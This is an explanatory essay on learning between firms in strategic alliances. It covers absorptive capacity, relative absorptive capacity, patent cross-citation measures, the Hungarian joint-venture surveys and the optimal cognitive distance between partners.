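# Relative absorptive capacity and learning races in strategic alliances

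## What does it mean for a firm to learn from a partner?

A strategic alliance is an agreement in which independent firms pool resources for a shared purpose, through a contract or a jointly owned company. Firms enter alliances to split the cost of an expensive project, reach a foreign market quickly or settle on a technical standard, and many also hope to learn from their partners. Management scholars have studied this learning and its risks since the late 1980s. Some study relative absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to learn from one particular partner, and others study learning races, alliances in which each partner tries to absorb the other's skills first so that it can gain bargaining power or leave. The same questions bear on whether rival developers of artificial intelligence could do safety research together without one of them learning more than it shares.

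All of this depends on what one counts as learning, and on how one would know that it had happened.

### The forms an alliance can take

Joint ventures were important in international business by the start of the twentieth century, when firms used them mainly to exploit natural resources. *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) describes how alliances spread after about 1975 into semiconductors, computers, software and commercial aircraft. Partners also began to do research and product development together, which exposes far more of each firm's knowledge to the other than running a mine together does.

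In a licence, the simplest form, one firm pays for permission to use a technology that another firm owns. Al-Laham, Amburgey and Baden-Fuller (2010), in *Who is My Partner and How Do We Dance?*, describe a case that has become common in biotechnology, in which a pharmaceutical company licenses an early-stage compound from its own research department to a biotechnology firm to save money. A research contract is similar, except that the buyer pays for work still to be done. A drug company might pay a specialist laboratory to test compounds for toxicity. In both arrangements, one firm supplies technology and the other pays for it, and their staff need little contact with each other.

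An equity joint venture requires more of the partners than a licence does. They set up a separate company and each hold shares in it, and their people often work there side by side. General Motors and Toyota did this in the 1980s with New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a car plant in California. A consortium brings in more than two firms, usually for research that all of them need and none wants to pay for alone. For example, a group of American chipmakers founded Sematech in 1987, with federal money, to improve their manufacturing methods. Two firms can also develop a product jointly or swap technologies without forming a new company, an arrangement that falls between a licence and a joint venture.

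Mowery and colleagues used a database of more than 9,000 alliances, of which 23% are equity joint ventures, 22% joint development agreements, 19% licences and 4% research contracts. These shares are rough because the compilers worked from published reports of new alliances.

The choice of a joint venture over a licence is usually explained by the kind of knowledge involved. A licence suits knowledge that its owner can package and price, but much of what a firm does well is hard to describe and uncertain in its results, which makes it difficult to sell by contract. A joint venture avoids this problem by putting people from both firms in the same place, under some common supervision. Still, the form of an alliance is only a loose guide to how much knowledge moves inside it. Al-Laham and colleagues treat licences as arrangements with little interaction, yet they acknowledge recent research which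 found that biotechnology firms share substantial knowledge under licence to advance development.

### Absorptive capacity

A firm gains little from exposure to a partner's knowledge if nobody in the firm can make sense of it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, introduced the standard term, absorptive capacity, which they define as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and "apply it to commercial ends". Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, call the 1990 article the field's founding paper and count more than 1,300 citations to it.

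The definition has three steps, and a firm can fail at any of them. For example, a drug company's partner may have a new way of searching for promising molecules. The company's chemists must first recognise that the method finds candidates their own would miss. They must then assimilate it by learning to run it and interpret the results. Finally, the company must apply it by changing its research programme so that the method leads to a drug it can sell. If the chemists master the method but go back to their old projects, the company has assimilated the knowledge without applying it.

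According to Cohen and Levinthal, a firm's ability to take these steps depends mostly on what it already knows. They base this argument on research into individual memory. People store a new idea by linking it to ideas they already hold, so someone who knows many related concepts can form more links and is more likely to recall the new idea later. For example, hearing a word many times does not teach it to someone who lacks the concept it labels. Similarly, students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier. In one study that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language, partly because the Pascal group better understood what various programming concepts meant.

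There is some dispute about why this happens. Experienced learners may have become better at learning, or they may simply have less left to learn. Cohen and Levinthal do not need to know which is true, because prior knowledge helps in both cases. The larger gap in their argument is between individual students and firms. They say themselves that a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because what one person learns from outside has to reach the colleagues who could use it. The memory experiments do not test that part of the claim.

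### Using a skill, acquiring it, and creating something new

People say that a firm "learned from" its partner in cases that have little in common. Suppose one firm designs an advanced chip and another manufactures it. The designer benefits from the manufacturer's skill every day, yet it may end the alliance knowing no more about running a chip factory than it did at the start. The two firms need to exchange only enough written information, such as specifications and test results, to fit their tasks together. Management scholars call this accessing, or using, a partner's knowledge. In *A Knowledge Accessing Theory of Strategic Alliances*, Grant and Baden-Fuller (2004) argue that this access is the primary advantage of alliances over both firms and markets, and that earlier scholars were too quick to assume that firms ally to acquire each other's knowledge.

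If the designer sends engineers to the factory and they come home able to run one, the designer has acquired the skill and keeps it when the alliance ends. *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances* (Hamel, 1991), a detailed study of nine alliances, is concerned with learning in this sense. Hamel complained that writers on alliances had seldom distinguished gaining access to a partner's skills from internalising them. A firm that only uses its partner's skill still depends on the partner, while a firm that has acquired it can do without the partner or compete with it. One firm may be content to use its partner's skills while its partner is acquiring skills from it.

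The two firms might also work out a manufacturing method that neither had before. Lubatkin, Florin and Lane (2001), in *Learning together and apart*, treat this as a separate kind of alliance, in which the aim is to create knowledge rather than acquire or transfer it. In their model, the partners repeatedly converge, diverge, and reorient themselves. Partners can succeed in creating knowledge together and still quarrel over who profits from it. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* separates the question of how partners develop knowledge jointly from the question of how they divide what they have learned.

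In practice these cases overlap. The chip designer's staff will pick up something about manufacturing from years of phone calls, even if nobody planned it. Terms also vary. Buckley, Glaister and colleagues (2009), in *Knowledge Accession and Knowledge Acquisition in Strategic Alliances*, write "accession" for what others call access. The distinction is still useful because findings about one kind of alliance often do not apply to another. Partners who only use each other's skills can specialise further and grow less alike, whereas partners who acquire each other's skills should grow more alike.

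How much of a skill a firm can acquire depends partly on whether anyone can write the skill down. Nonaka (1994), in *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, adopts the philosopher Michael Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can pass on explicit knowledge in formal, systematic language, such as a formula, a drawing or a manual. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words or documents. It includes practical skills and the working picture of the world that a person uses to decide what deserves attention. For example, a machine's settings are explicit knowledge, while the operator's sense that the machine is about to go wrong is largely tacit. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, a later defence of Nonaka's theory, places the two along a continuum, and most real know-how contains some of each. The tacit part is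 harder to pass between firms and harder for researchers to observe.

### How researchers measure learning

The most direct way to find out whether a firm has learned from its partner is to ask its managers. In a typical survey, they rate how much the firm has learned about a technology or a method, say from 1 to 7, and the researcher combines the answers into a score. The questions can be quite detailed. In *Absorptive capacity, learning, and performance in international joint ventures*, Lane, Salk and Lyles (2001) returned to a group of joint ventures in Hungary three years after an earlier study to examine learning from their foreign parent companies. According to Volberda and colleagues, Lane and his colleagues developed separate measures for recognising, assimilating and using knowledge.

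Lane and colleagues also measured learning separately from performance. Trust and management support from the foreign parents were associated with better performance but not with more learning, which they had not expected. A researcher who used commercial success as a measure of learning would have wrongly concluded that trust was associated with more learning.

Surveys can capture tacit know-how, which is their main strength, but their ratings are managers' opinions. The manager of a thriving alliance may credit it with lessons that came from elsewhere, and may not notice a habit that staff picked up without thinking. Managers are also poorly placed to judge what the partner has learned from them, which is essential information in studying a learning race.

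Patents offer evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. When the United States Patent and Trademark Office grants a patent, the officer in charge lists the earlier patents on which the invention builds, much as a scholar lists sources. If firm A is absorbing technology from firm B, A's new patents should cite B's patents more often. Mowery and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, the cross-citation rate:

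*Cross-citation rate of A to B = citations to B's patents in A's patents ÷ all citations in A's patents*

In an invented example, A's patents from before the alliance contain 200 citations, of which 4 go to B, a rate of 2%. Its patents from after the alliance contain 300 citations, of which 12 go to B, a rate of 4%. Citations to B have tripled, but the rate has only doubled because it adjusts for the rise in A's total citations. On this measure, B's share of the outside technology A draws on has risen by 2 percentage points.

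Real rates are mostly much lower. In the 792 alliances that Mowery and colleagues examined, an average of about 0.3% of a firm's patent citations before the alliance were to its future partner's patents. The rate ranged from zero to 50%. Some firms cited very few patents in total, and one citation moves the rate by ten percentage points for a firm with only ten.

Mowery and colleagues also use these figures to measure the pair's technological overlap, adding A's rate of citing B to B's rate of citing A. Suppose B gave A 6 of its 200 citations before the alliance (3%) and 5 of 200 afterwards (2.5%). Since A's rate rose from 2% to 4%, the overlap rises from 5% to 6.5%, and the two firms count as having moved closer together. The sum doesn't show that A drew more on B while B drew slightly less on A, so finding out which partner learned more requires looking at the two rates separately.

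Researchers use the change in overlap between partners over the life of an alliance as a proxy for learning. They use the level of overlap before the alliance as a proxy for the partners' capacity to learn from each other, following Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning that related prior knowledge makes new knowledge easier to absorb. Because prior overlap describes the pair, it is closer to relative absorptive capacity than a firm's total research spending, which measures what the firm puts into research but indicates little about what it can now do.

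Two firms may also start citing each other more because their whole industry has moved in one direction. To allow for this, Mowery and colleagues compared the alliances they studied, all from 1985 and 1986, with 858 random pairs of firms that had no alliance with each other. They calculated the "before" citation rates from patents issued by the end of 1984 and the "after" rates from patents the firms applied for from 1987 onwards.

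Even with such care, patents give a partial view. They contain explicit knowledge. Mowery and colleagues assume that tacit know-how travels with it, and they cite support for this, but the assumption is least convincing in a case like a car plant, where the valuable knowledge may be how to run a shift. Firms also patent more readily in some industries than in others. The patent officer draws up the final list of citations, usually with the applicant's help, so a citation does not prove that the inventors knew of the partner's work. And because the researchers pooled the patents of each parent company and all its subsidiaries, learning that transformed one small division could be undetectable in the total.

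A fall in overlap is even harder to interpret, because it might mean that the partners tried to learn and failed, or that they never tried and each used the other's skills while specialising in its own. Mowery and colleagues found falling overlap in a substantial subset of the alliances they studied. They favour specialisation as the explanation, but the citation counts alone cannot rule out failed learning.

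Other researchers infer learning from how alliances end. *Learning from competing partners* treats outcomes such as one partner's takeover of the alliance as signs that a partner has learned. This is even more indirect, since firms buy each other out for many reasons. Case studies like Hamel's come closest to the events because the researcher can ask who learned what, from whom and how, but they cover few alliances, and a reader cannot tell how typical those are. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* finds that many earlier case studies and one-off surveys did not consider both how open a firm was to its partner and how ready it was to learn, or how each partner's behaviour affected the other's over time. Some researchers have followed alliances for longer, as Inkpen and Dinur did with ventures between North American and Japanese firms in *Knowledge Management Processes and International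 Joint Ventures*, but such work is slow and the samples stay small.

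## Why does a firm learn more from some partners than from others?

Cohen and Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a property of a single firm. Researchers often measure it by the firm's spending on research and development (R&D), which gives the firm the same score in every alliance it enters. That score cannot explain why the same firm may learn quickly from one partner and hardly at all from another.

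Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, pointed out that the usual definition of absorptive capacity implies that a firm can learn equally well from every other organisation. They proposed relative absorptive capacity instead, which describes a pair of firms, a student and the teacher whose knowledge it learns. These roles apply to one transfer at a time. In an alliance with a biotechnology firm, a drug company may be the student in genetics and the teacher in running clinical trials, and it may be much better able to learn genetics than its partner is to learn how to run trials.

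The fit between a student firm and its teacher matters mainly in interactive learning, one of three kinds listed in StudySmart's *Lane & Lubatkin (1998)*, a set of revision questions on the article. The other two, passive and active learning, give a firm only what any outsider can observe. A firm learns passively when, for example, its scientists read another firm's papers, and actively when they take apart a competitor's product. Interactive learning brings the two firms close enough for the student to pick up some of what outsiders can't observe, which competitors find harder to imitate.

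### Three kinds of similarity

Lane and Lubatkin argue that a student firm learns best from a teacher firm that resembles it in what it knows, how it handles knowledge and what it wants the knowledge for. These are know-what, know-how and know-why in the StudySmart questions. They correspond roughly to recognising, assimilating and applying outside knowledge, the three steps in Cohen and Levinthal's definition of absorptive capacity.

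Firms with similar know-what draw on the same scientific, technical or academic knowledge. A student firm whose biologists already know the teacher's field can tell which of the teacher's results are new and which matter. But if the two firms knew all the same things, the student would have nothing to learn, so Lane and Lubatkin separate basic knowledge, the general principles of a field, from the specialised knowledge a firm builds on it. The student needs some grasp of the basics behind what it wants to learn, but part of the teacher's knowledge should be different enough for the student to use it creatively.

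For example, two firms might both understand how the immune system recognises a virus, while only one knows how to manufacture antibodies in bulk. The other has the background to follow an explanation and a good reason to want one. A researcher who used a single overall measure of knowledge similarity would miss this, because a firm that shared its partner's specialism would seem best placed to learn, even though it had little left to learn.

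Know-how here means only the way a firm processes knowledge, which depends on its structure and pay policies. Structure includes formalisation, the extent to which written rules govern people's work, and centralisation, the extent to which a few people at the top make the decisions. Suppose the teacher's scientists change an experiment whenever a result surprises them, while the student's scientists need a committee's approval for each change. The student can copy the teacher's written method, but its scientists lack the freedom that the method relies on.

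Pay is useful to researchers partly because it visibly reflects what a firm values. Scientists who earn bonuses for patents will probably treat a half-finished idea differently from scientists whose pay rises with seniority. Lyles, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2003), in *Revisiting Absorptive Capacity in IJVs in Transitional Economies*, restate this part of the theory as the compatibility of the two firms' values and norms, which is a broader concept than structure and pay and harder to measure.

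Know-why concerns commercial aims. Management scholars call a firm's operational priorities its dominant logic, roughly its managers' shared view of how the business makes money and which projects deserve support. If both firms sell expensive treatments for rare diseases, the student can easily see how the teacher's discovery might become a product. A student that sells cheap generic drugs in large volumes may fully understand the discovery but still find no use for it.

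Similarity in structure, pay and aims is mutual. A drug company's pay policies resemble a biotechnology firm's as much as the biotechnology firm's resemble the drug company's. Such similarities can help explain why one alliance produces more learning than another, but they cannot by themselves explain why one partner learns more than the other. Familiarity with the partner's knowledge, however, can be one-sided. The drug company may employ many geneticists while the biotechnology firm employs nobody who has run a clinical trial. Uneven learning must come from this kind of difference, or from factors other than similarity, such as how much each firm wants to learn.

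### The test on drug and biotechnology firms

Lane and Lubatkin tested their theory on R&D alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms. As they predicted, firms learned more from partners that were similar to them in five ways: their basic knowledge, the formalisation of their lower management, the centralisation of their research, their pay practices and their research communities. Basic knowledge belongs to know-what, while formalisation, centralisation and pay belong to know-how. Research communities, the groups of scientists who work on the same problems, come closest to know-why, although two firms in the same community can have quite different plans for making money.

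These measures also explained more of the differences in learning than R&D spending did. Volberda and colleagues take this to mean that R&D is less relevant than similarity when firms share or transfer knowledge. But a drug company's research budget is the same whichever partner it is dealing with, so it cannot explain why the company learns more from some partners than from others. Measures that describe the pair can differ from one alliance to the next, which gives them a built-in advantage in the comparison. The result is a good reason for researchers to look at both firms, but higher research spending might still help a firm learn from all its partners.

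Lane and Lubatkin found that more similar pairs of firms tended to learn more. They did not show that learning rises in proportion to similarity, so that a pair with twice the similarity learns twice as much. Their finding is compatible with learning that rises steeply at first and then levels off. There is also no obvious sense in which one pair's pay policies are "twice as similar" as another's.

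The sample also limits the conclusion. Every pair of firms in it had already chosen to work together, and drug and biotechnology firms all know some biology. The study therefore cannot show how much a firm would learn from a partner whose science is completely foreign to it, or from one nearly identical to itself. It may also overstate the importance of shared science, because much of what these firms want from each other is scientific. In a car plant, basic knowledge might matter less and the organisation of work more.

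Similarity can also result from learning. A student firm that admires its teacher's research may copy the teacher's pay scheme too, and a researcher who compares the two firms afterwards will find a similarity that did not exist when the alliance began. Mowery and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the overlap in partners' patent citations before the alliance. They found that this overlap helps explain how much technological capability passes between partners, at least in some alliances. The finding gives qualified support to Lane and Lubatkin's claim about know-what, but it does not test their claim about know-how, because patents do not show how a firm pays its scientists or who approves their experiments.

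### One student and two teachers

How the different similarities combine matters, as an invented example shows. A large drug company wants a better way to pick out promising compounds and could learn from either of two firms. One is a small firm that tests compounds on human cells. The drug company's biologists know this science well, but the small firm has few written procedures, lets its scientists choose their own experiments and pays them partly in shares. The other is a large company that uses statistical models to predict how compounds will behave. Its committees and pay grades are much like the drug company's, but the drug company employs hardly any statisticians.

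Suppose a researcher rates how similar each teacher is to the student, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar), on Lane and Lubatkin's five measures.

| Similarity to the student | Cell-testing firm | Modelling firm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 5 | 1 |
| Research communities | 4 | 2 |
| Formalisation of lower management | 1 | 5 |
| Centralisation of research | 2 | 4 |
| Pay practices | 1 | 5 |
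| Total | 13 | 17 |

The modelling firm scores higher, but only because three of the five measures concern organisation. If basic knowledge counts three times as much as each of the others, the cell-testing firm leads 23 to 19. To choose between its teachers, the drug company would need to know how much each similarity contributes to learning.

Adding up the scores also assumes that strength in one respect makes up for weakness in another. This may be wrong, since a firm has to recognise, assimilate and apply new knowledge, and failure at any step stops the process. Suppose the drug company has a 90% chance of recognising what is valuable in the cell-testing firm's work, a 30% chance of assimilating it and a 60% chance of applying it. If each chance assumes success at the step before, the drug company's chance of completing all three steps is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 16%. With the modelling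 firm, the chances of recognising and assimilating are swapped, so the overall chance is the same. A third partner with a 60% chance at every step would give an overall chance of about 22%, although its three figures add up to the same total. On this view, a partner that is fairly similar in every respect is better than one that is very close in some and very distant in others.

The drug company would also need to prepare differently for each of the two original teachers. To learn from the modelling firm, it should hire statisticians before the alliance starts. Otherwise its staff may learn to run the models without being able to tell when a prediction is unreliable. To learn from the cell-testing firm, it might set up a small unit in which scientists can change an experiment without asking a committee. Those scientists would probably learn the method, but the company would then have to spread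 it to the rest of its staff.

### Joint ventures in Hungary

Surveys of joint ventures in Hungary in 1993, 1996 and 2001 applied these ideas outside the drug industry. After communist rule ended, managers in Hungary needed skills that the old system had not taught them, and joint ventures with foreign firms were one way to acquire them. In these studies, the student is the joint venture and the teacher is its foreign parent, the firm from abroad that owns part of it.

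In *Knowledge acquisition from foreign parents in international joint ventures*, Lyles and Salk (1996) analysed the first survey. They found that ventures learned more when they were flexible and had clearly stated goals, and when the foreign parent trained their managers and took on an explicit duty to pass on skills and technology. The third of ventures that learned most also made significantly more use of staff sent from abroad than those that learned little. Ventures with more cultural conflict learned less, but the effect was statistically significant only in ventures that the partners owned equally, perhaps because neither partner could overrule the other.

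Most of these factors are actions that partners take, whereas Lane and Lubatkin's five similarities are mostly characteristics of the partners. This suggests that a firm might also learn more from a partner that makes more effort to teach.

Lane and colleagues used the 1996 survey to study which factors went with more learning. Lyles and colleagues asked much the same question in a 2001 survey of 120 ventures but got quite different answers.

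| Factor | Went with more learning in 1996? | Went with more learning in 2001? |
|---|---|---|
| Venture and parent in related businesses | Yes | No |
| Cultural compatibility | Yes | No |
| Flexibility of the venture | Yes | Weakly, and not with all factors included |
| Training by the foreign parent | Yes | Weakly, and not with all factors included |
| Trust | No | Yes |
| Management support from the foreign parent | No | Yes |

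Related businesses and compatible cultures, the two factors closest to Lane and Lubatkin's idea, mattered in 1996 but had no significant effect of their own in 2001. Lyles and colleagues suggest that the ventures, most of which were at least eight years old by then, had matured and relied less on the factors in the original model. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the 2001 analysis left out one factor from 1996, the knowledge that a venture had gained earlier from its parent, and measured trust and relatedness differently. It used several questions about relatedness and four about trust instead of the single trust question from 1996, which Lyles and colleagues think captured trust less well.

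Trust and management support may matter less than the 2001 figures imply. One manager in each venture answered all the questions, so a manager who was pleased with the foreign parent may have given high ratings throughout. Some questions also overlap. The score for management support includes how much the parent contributed in product and manufacturing technology, and the score for learning includes how much the venture had learned about technology and manufacturing processes. A manager who reports one is likely to report the other, so part of the link between the two scores comes from how they were measured. One of the trust questions was whether the two sides could understand each other well and quickly, which is close to asking whether the venture found its parent easy to learn from.

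Related businesses may also have mattered more in 2001 than the table suggests. Taken alone, relatedness had a correlation of 0.26 with learning (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It also correlated with training by the foreign parent (0.35) and with management support (0.26). Foreign firms may have put more effort into teaching ventures whose business they understood. If so, relatedness would increase learning through teaching, and a calculation that holds teaching constant would hide that effect.

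Lyles and colleagues also showed the managers ten diagrams, asked which best matched the knowledge their venture had acquired since it began, and sorted the answers into groups. In about 29% of the ventures, little or no knowledge had ever arrived from the foreign parent. These ventures averaged about 11 for relatedness, on a scale from 4 to 20, whereas the three groups that had learned something all averaged between 16 and 17. Among the ventures that learned, then, average relatedness barely differed from one pattern of learning to another. This looks more like a threshold than a steady rise, which is another reason to doubt that learning is proportional to similarity.

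Differences in teaching could also explain the same comparison. Of the ventures that had learned nothing, nine out of ten had no employees from the foreign partner, and two thirds were majority Hungarian-owned. As a group, they also scored about half as high as the others for training. Many of these ventures may have had no one to teach them, however similar the partners were.

The ventures that learned nothing also did not perform noticeably worse in business. In their text, Lyles and colleagues report no significant difference in performance between the groups. They mark the difference as significant in one table, but the averages range only from 24.8 to 25.9, and the mark may belong to the next row, where the learning scores differ widely. In the two earlier surveys, learning from the foreign parent was associated with better performance. Lyles and colleagues suggest that by 2001 the ventures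 could develop their own knowledge and depended less on their parents.

The Hungarian results may not apply to alliances between rivals. A foreign parent owns part of the venture and profits if it does well, so it usually has good reason to teach. A firm that fears its partner will use the knowledge to compete against it has less reason to teach, and trust and training would not come as easily. Lyles and colleagues also say that they do not know how knowledge flows from the venture to the parent.

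### How learning changes over time

In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) tracked patent citations between alliance partners over time. This method doesn't rely on memory, unlike asking managers to choose a diagram that describes eight or more years of learning. The researchers found that learning follows an inverted U, rising after the alliance begins and later falling.

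The rise would make sense if partners need time to find out who knows what and to get used to each other's way of working. Part of it may also be delay, because it takes time to turn something learned from a partner into an invention and then a patent application. The fall might mean that the student has learned most of what it wanted or that the partners have lost interest, but the shape of the curve does not show which.

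The effect of similarity also changes as the alliance goes on. Schildt and colleagues found that technological similarity increases learning only modestly in the initial stages, but that moderate levels of it increase knowledge flows substantially. This suggests that most of the benefit comes later, perhaps because shared science helps partners less in their first meetings than in the detailed work that follows, when the student has to adapt what it has learned. If so, a researcher who measured learning after one year would find a weaker link with similarity than one who measured it after five.

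Moderate similarity was enough for a substantial increase, which also suggests that the closest possible partner may not be the best teacher, as Lane and Lubatkin had reasoned about specialised knowledge. An average curve can also hide a lot of variation between ventures. In the 2001 survey in Hungary, about 27% of managers said their venture had learned a great deal early on and little recently, but another 18% said learning had dipped and then recovered, and 6% said it had never stopped.

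But technological similarity is only the know-what part of the theory. The Hungarian surveys came closest to measuring know-how with their questions about cultural misunderstandings, but they did not compare the two firms' pay or structure. The main evidence that a student firm learns more from a teacher firm that pays and organises its scientists in a similar way is therefore Lane and Lubatkin's own test, which covered a single industry.

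## Should a partner's knowledge be close to one's own or distant?

Lane and Lubatkin thought that a student firm should share its teacher's basic knowledge but not all of its specialised knowledge, which leaves open how much difference is best. A firm will understand almost everything a very similar partner explains, but little of it will be new. If the partner comes from an unfamiliar field, most of what it knows will be new, but the firm may not be able to follow it. Bart Nooteboom argued in the 1990s that a firm learns most from a partner somewhere in between, at the optimal cognitive distance.

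Cognitive distance is how much two firms differ in what they know and how they interpret it. Nooteboom argues that people who have lived and worked in different surroundings come to understand and judge the world differently. A firm's employees need some basic shared perceptions and values to work together, and firms with different histories develop different ones. For example, chemists at a drug company might see an unexpected side effect as a reason to drop a compound, while chemists at a pesticide firm might see it as the start of a product.

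According to *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity* (Nooteboom, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2006), researchers in several fields had treated distance only as a problem. Scholars of international business, for instance, mostly studied how firms learn to cope with foreign ways of working, and rarely asked whether a firm could use those ways to improve its business at home.

### Novelty and understanding

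A simple formula shows why learning might peak at a middle distance. Let the distance between two firms, *d*, run from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The share of the partner's knowledge that is new to the firm rises with distance, so let it equal *d*. The share that the firm can understand falls with distance, so let it equal 1 − *bd*, where *b* is the rate at which understanding fades. The firm learns only what is both new and understandable:

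*Learning = d × (1 − bd)*

If *b* is 1, learning is zero at both ends of the scale and reaches its highest value, 0.25, at a distance of 0.5. A firm with more absorptive capacity has a lower *b* because it can understand more distant knowledge. Learning peaks at *d* = 1/(2*b*), so if *b* is 0.8, the peak moves to 0.625, where learning is about 0.31.

| Distance from the partner | Learning if *b* = 1 | Learning if *b* = 0.8 |
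|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.625 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The better absorber should therefore choose a more distant partner. Its advantage is tiny with a close partner, because almost any firm could understand one, but at a distance of 0.9 it learns nearly three times as much as the other firm. A manager doesn't need to find the exact peak, because the better absorber loses only about 0.01 by choosing a partner at 0.5 instead of 0.625.

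Under the formula, two partners can also learn unequally, because the distance between them is the same for both but their absorptive capacities may differ. If the two firms in the table allied with each other, they would learn almost equally at a distance of 0.1, but at 0.9 one would learn far more than the other, even if neither tried harder or hid anything.

Nooteboom and colleagues use a more general version, in which even an identical partner can be of some use. Understanding falls linearly with distance and novelty value rises linearly, and each line can have any starting height and slope. The best distance depends heavily on how much novelty is worth. If understanding is 1 − *d* and novelty value is 0.5 + *d*, learning peaks at a distance of 0.25. If novelty value is instead 1 + 0.5*d*, so that a close partner is already quite useful and distance adds less, learning falls from the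 start and the closest partner is best.

### New fields and familiar ones

Nooteboom and colleagues expected the best distance between partners' knowledge to depend on what the firm is trying to do. They adopted the organisation theorist James March's distinction between exploration, which means experimenting with new alternatives, and exploitation, which means refining and extending existing technology. A firm that explores needs ideas it doesn't have, so it benefits more from a partner whose knowledge is distant from its own. A firm that wants to make a known process slightly cheaper mainly needs a partner who understands the process.

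They tested this on 116 large chemical, car and pharmaceutical companies, which formed 994 technology alliances between 1986 and 1996. They measured technological distance by comparing how heavily each company and its partners specialised in each of about 400 patent classes, and put the result on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a company's new patent as exploratory if it fell in a class where the company had not patented in the previous five years, and the class kept that status for three years. They counted all other new patents as exploitative.

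For exploratory patents, the researchers found the inverted U that Nooteboom had predicted, with a peak at a distance of 38.1. They report that performance was 162% higher at the peak than at zero distance, but this figure appears to come from the logarithmic scale on which they fitted the curve. Their coefficients imply about five times as many patents at the peak as at zero distance. The comparison is hypothetical because no company in the sample had partners at zero distance, and the lowest average distance was 4.7.

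Distance only reduced the number of exploitative patents. A company whose partners were at an average distance of 45 would expect about 9% fewer of these patents than one whose partners were at 35. When the researchers let the effect of distance vary in a more complicated way with the size of a company's patent portfolio, the number of exploitative patents rose with distance and then fell, but distance still mattered much less than it did for exploratory patents.

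Companies with more recent patents innovated more at every distance in the sample, but this advantage shrank as partners became more distant. Nooteboom and colleagues had treated a large stock of recent patents as a sign of absorptive capacity, so they had expected companies with many patents to gain more from distant partners, as in the formula above. In the simpler of the two models that include patents, the coefficients imply a best distance of about 42 for a company with no recent patents and about 34 for one with a thousand.

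The researchers' explanation, the "boredom hypothesis", is that a company that already knows a great deal finds less that is new at any given distance, so they conclude that it has to look further away for novelty. This is true if the company wants as much novelty as before. But understanding still declines with distance, and in the researchers' own algebra the best distance is shorter for a company that gains less novelty from each added unit of distance. The advice that companies with high absorptive capacity should choose distant partners therefore has weaker support than the simple formula suggests. It holds if absorptive capacity only improves understanding, but in practice the research that helps a company understand its partner also leaves it with less to learn.

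### Contracts and joint ventures

In *R&D Alliances and Firm Performance*, Sampson (2007) found a similar curve in a different industry. She studied 463 research alliances in telecommunications equipment that began between 1991 and 1993 and involved 487 firms from 34 countries. She counted the patents each firm applied for in the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

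Her measure of distance compares how two firms spread their patents across classes. She multiplies the two firms' counts in each class, adds up the products, divides the sum by the "length" of each firm's list (the square root of the sum of its squared counts) and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one firm has 3 patents in radio and 4 in switching, while its partner has 3 in switching and 4 in optical fibre. They overlap only in switching, so the sum of the products is 4 × 3 = 12. Each list has a length of 5, so the distance is 1 − 12/(5 × 5), or 0.52. Two firms with no class in common are at a distance of 1, however many patents they have.

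On this scale, innovation peaked at a distance of 0.62. Sampson estimates that an otherwise typical firm would have 27 weighted patents at the smallest distance in the sample, 398 near the peak and 83 at the greatest distance. Her 0.62 can't be compared directly with Nooteboom and colleagues' 38.1 because the scales differ. Firms with completely unrelated specialisms score 1 on her scale but only about 50 out of 100 on theirs, where the upper half is for firms with opposed specialisms.

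Sampson also compared equity joint ventures with contractual alliances. She expected joint ventures to cope better with distance because their staff work under shared management and develop common routines, which helps them understand each other. A joint board also lets each parent monitor the other, which makes both more willing to share. In terms of the formula, a joint venture lowers *b*. As she expected, the peak came at a greater distance for joint ventures (0.76) than for contractual alliances (0.63). Contractual alliances did better when the partners were less than 0.53 apart, perhaps because close partners have little trouble understanding each other and a joint board slows their decisions.

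The direction of this result is more believable than its size. At a distance of 0.68, Sampson's estimates give 11,274 weighted patents for a typical firm in a joint venture and 306 for one in a contract. No firm in her sample had more than 6,420. Only 65 of the alliances were joint ventures, and she fitted a separate curve and a dozen other effects to them, which is a lot to estimate from so few cases.

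The surrounding network may also change how much distance a firm can manage. In *Network embeddedness and the exploration of novel technologies*, Gilsing, Nooteboom and colleagues (2008) conclude that success in exploration depends jointly on technological distance, the firm's position in the network of alliances, and the network's density, meaning the share of possible links between firms that exist. This makes sense because a firm whose partners also work with each other can ask one of them to help it interpret another, but it may also hear the same ideas from all of them. Özman and Llerena, in *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, list this study among those that found an inverted U. It is only partly independent confirmation, because the same five researchers also tested the curve on chemical, car and drug companies.

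### When closeness seems to help

Özman and Llerena looked for the same curve but did not find it. They examined 223 pairs of firms in 128 non-equity technology alliances from 1984 to 1987, and measured overlap as the sum of the two firms' cross-citation rates. Pairs with more overlap in the five years before the alliance also had more in the five years after it ended. If firms can be too similar, this effect should weaken among the closest pairs, but it did not weaken significantly.

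However, hardly any of these pairs were close. Their overlap before the alliance averaged 0.5% and never exceeded 9.5%, on a measure that can reach 200%. The estimates that allow for a curve would place its peak at an overlap of about 7%. With so few pairs near that level, the researchers could not have seen much of a decline even if there was one, so their result is at most weak evidence against the inverted U.

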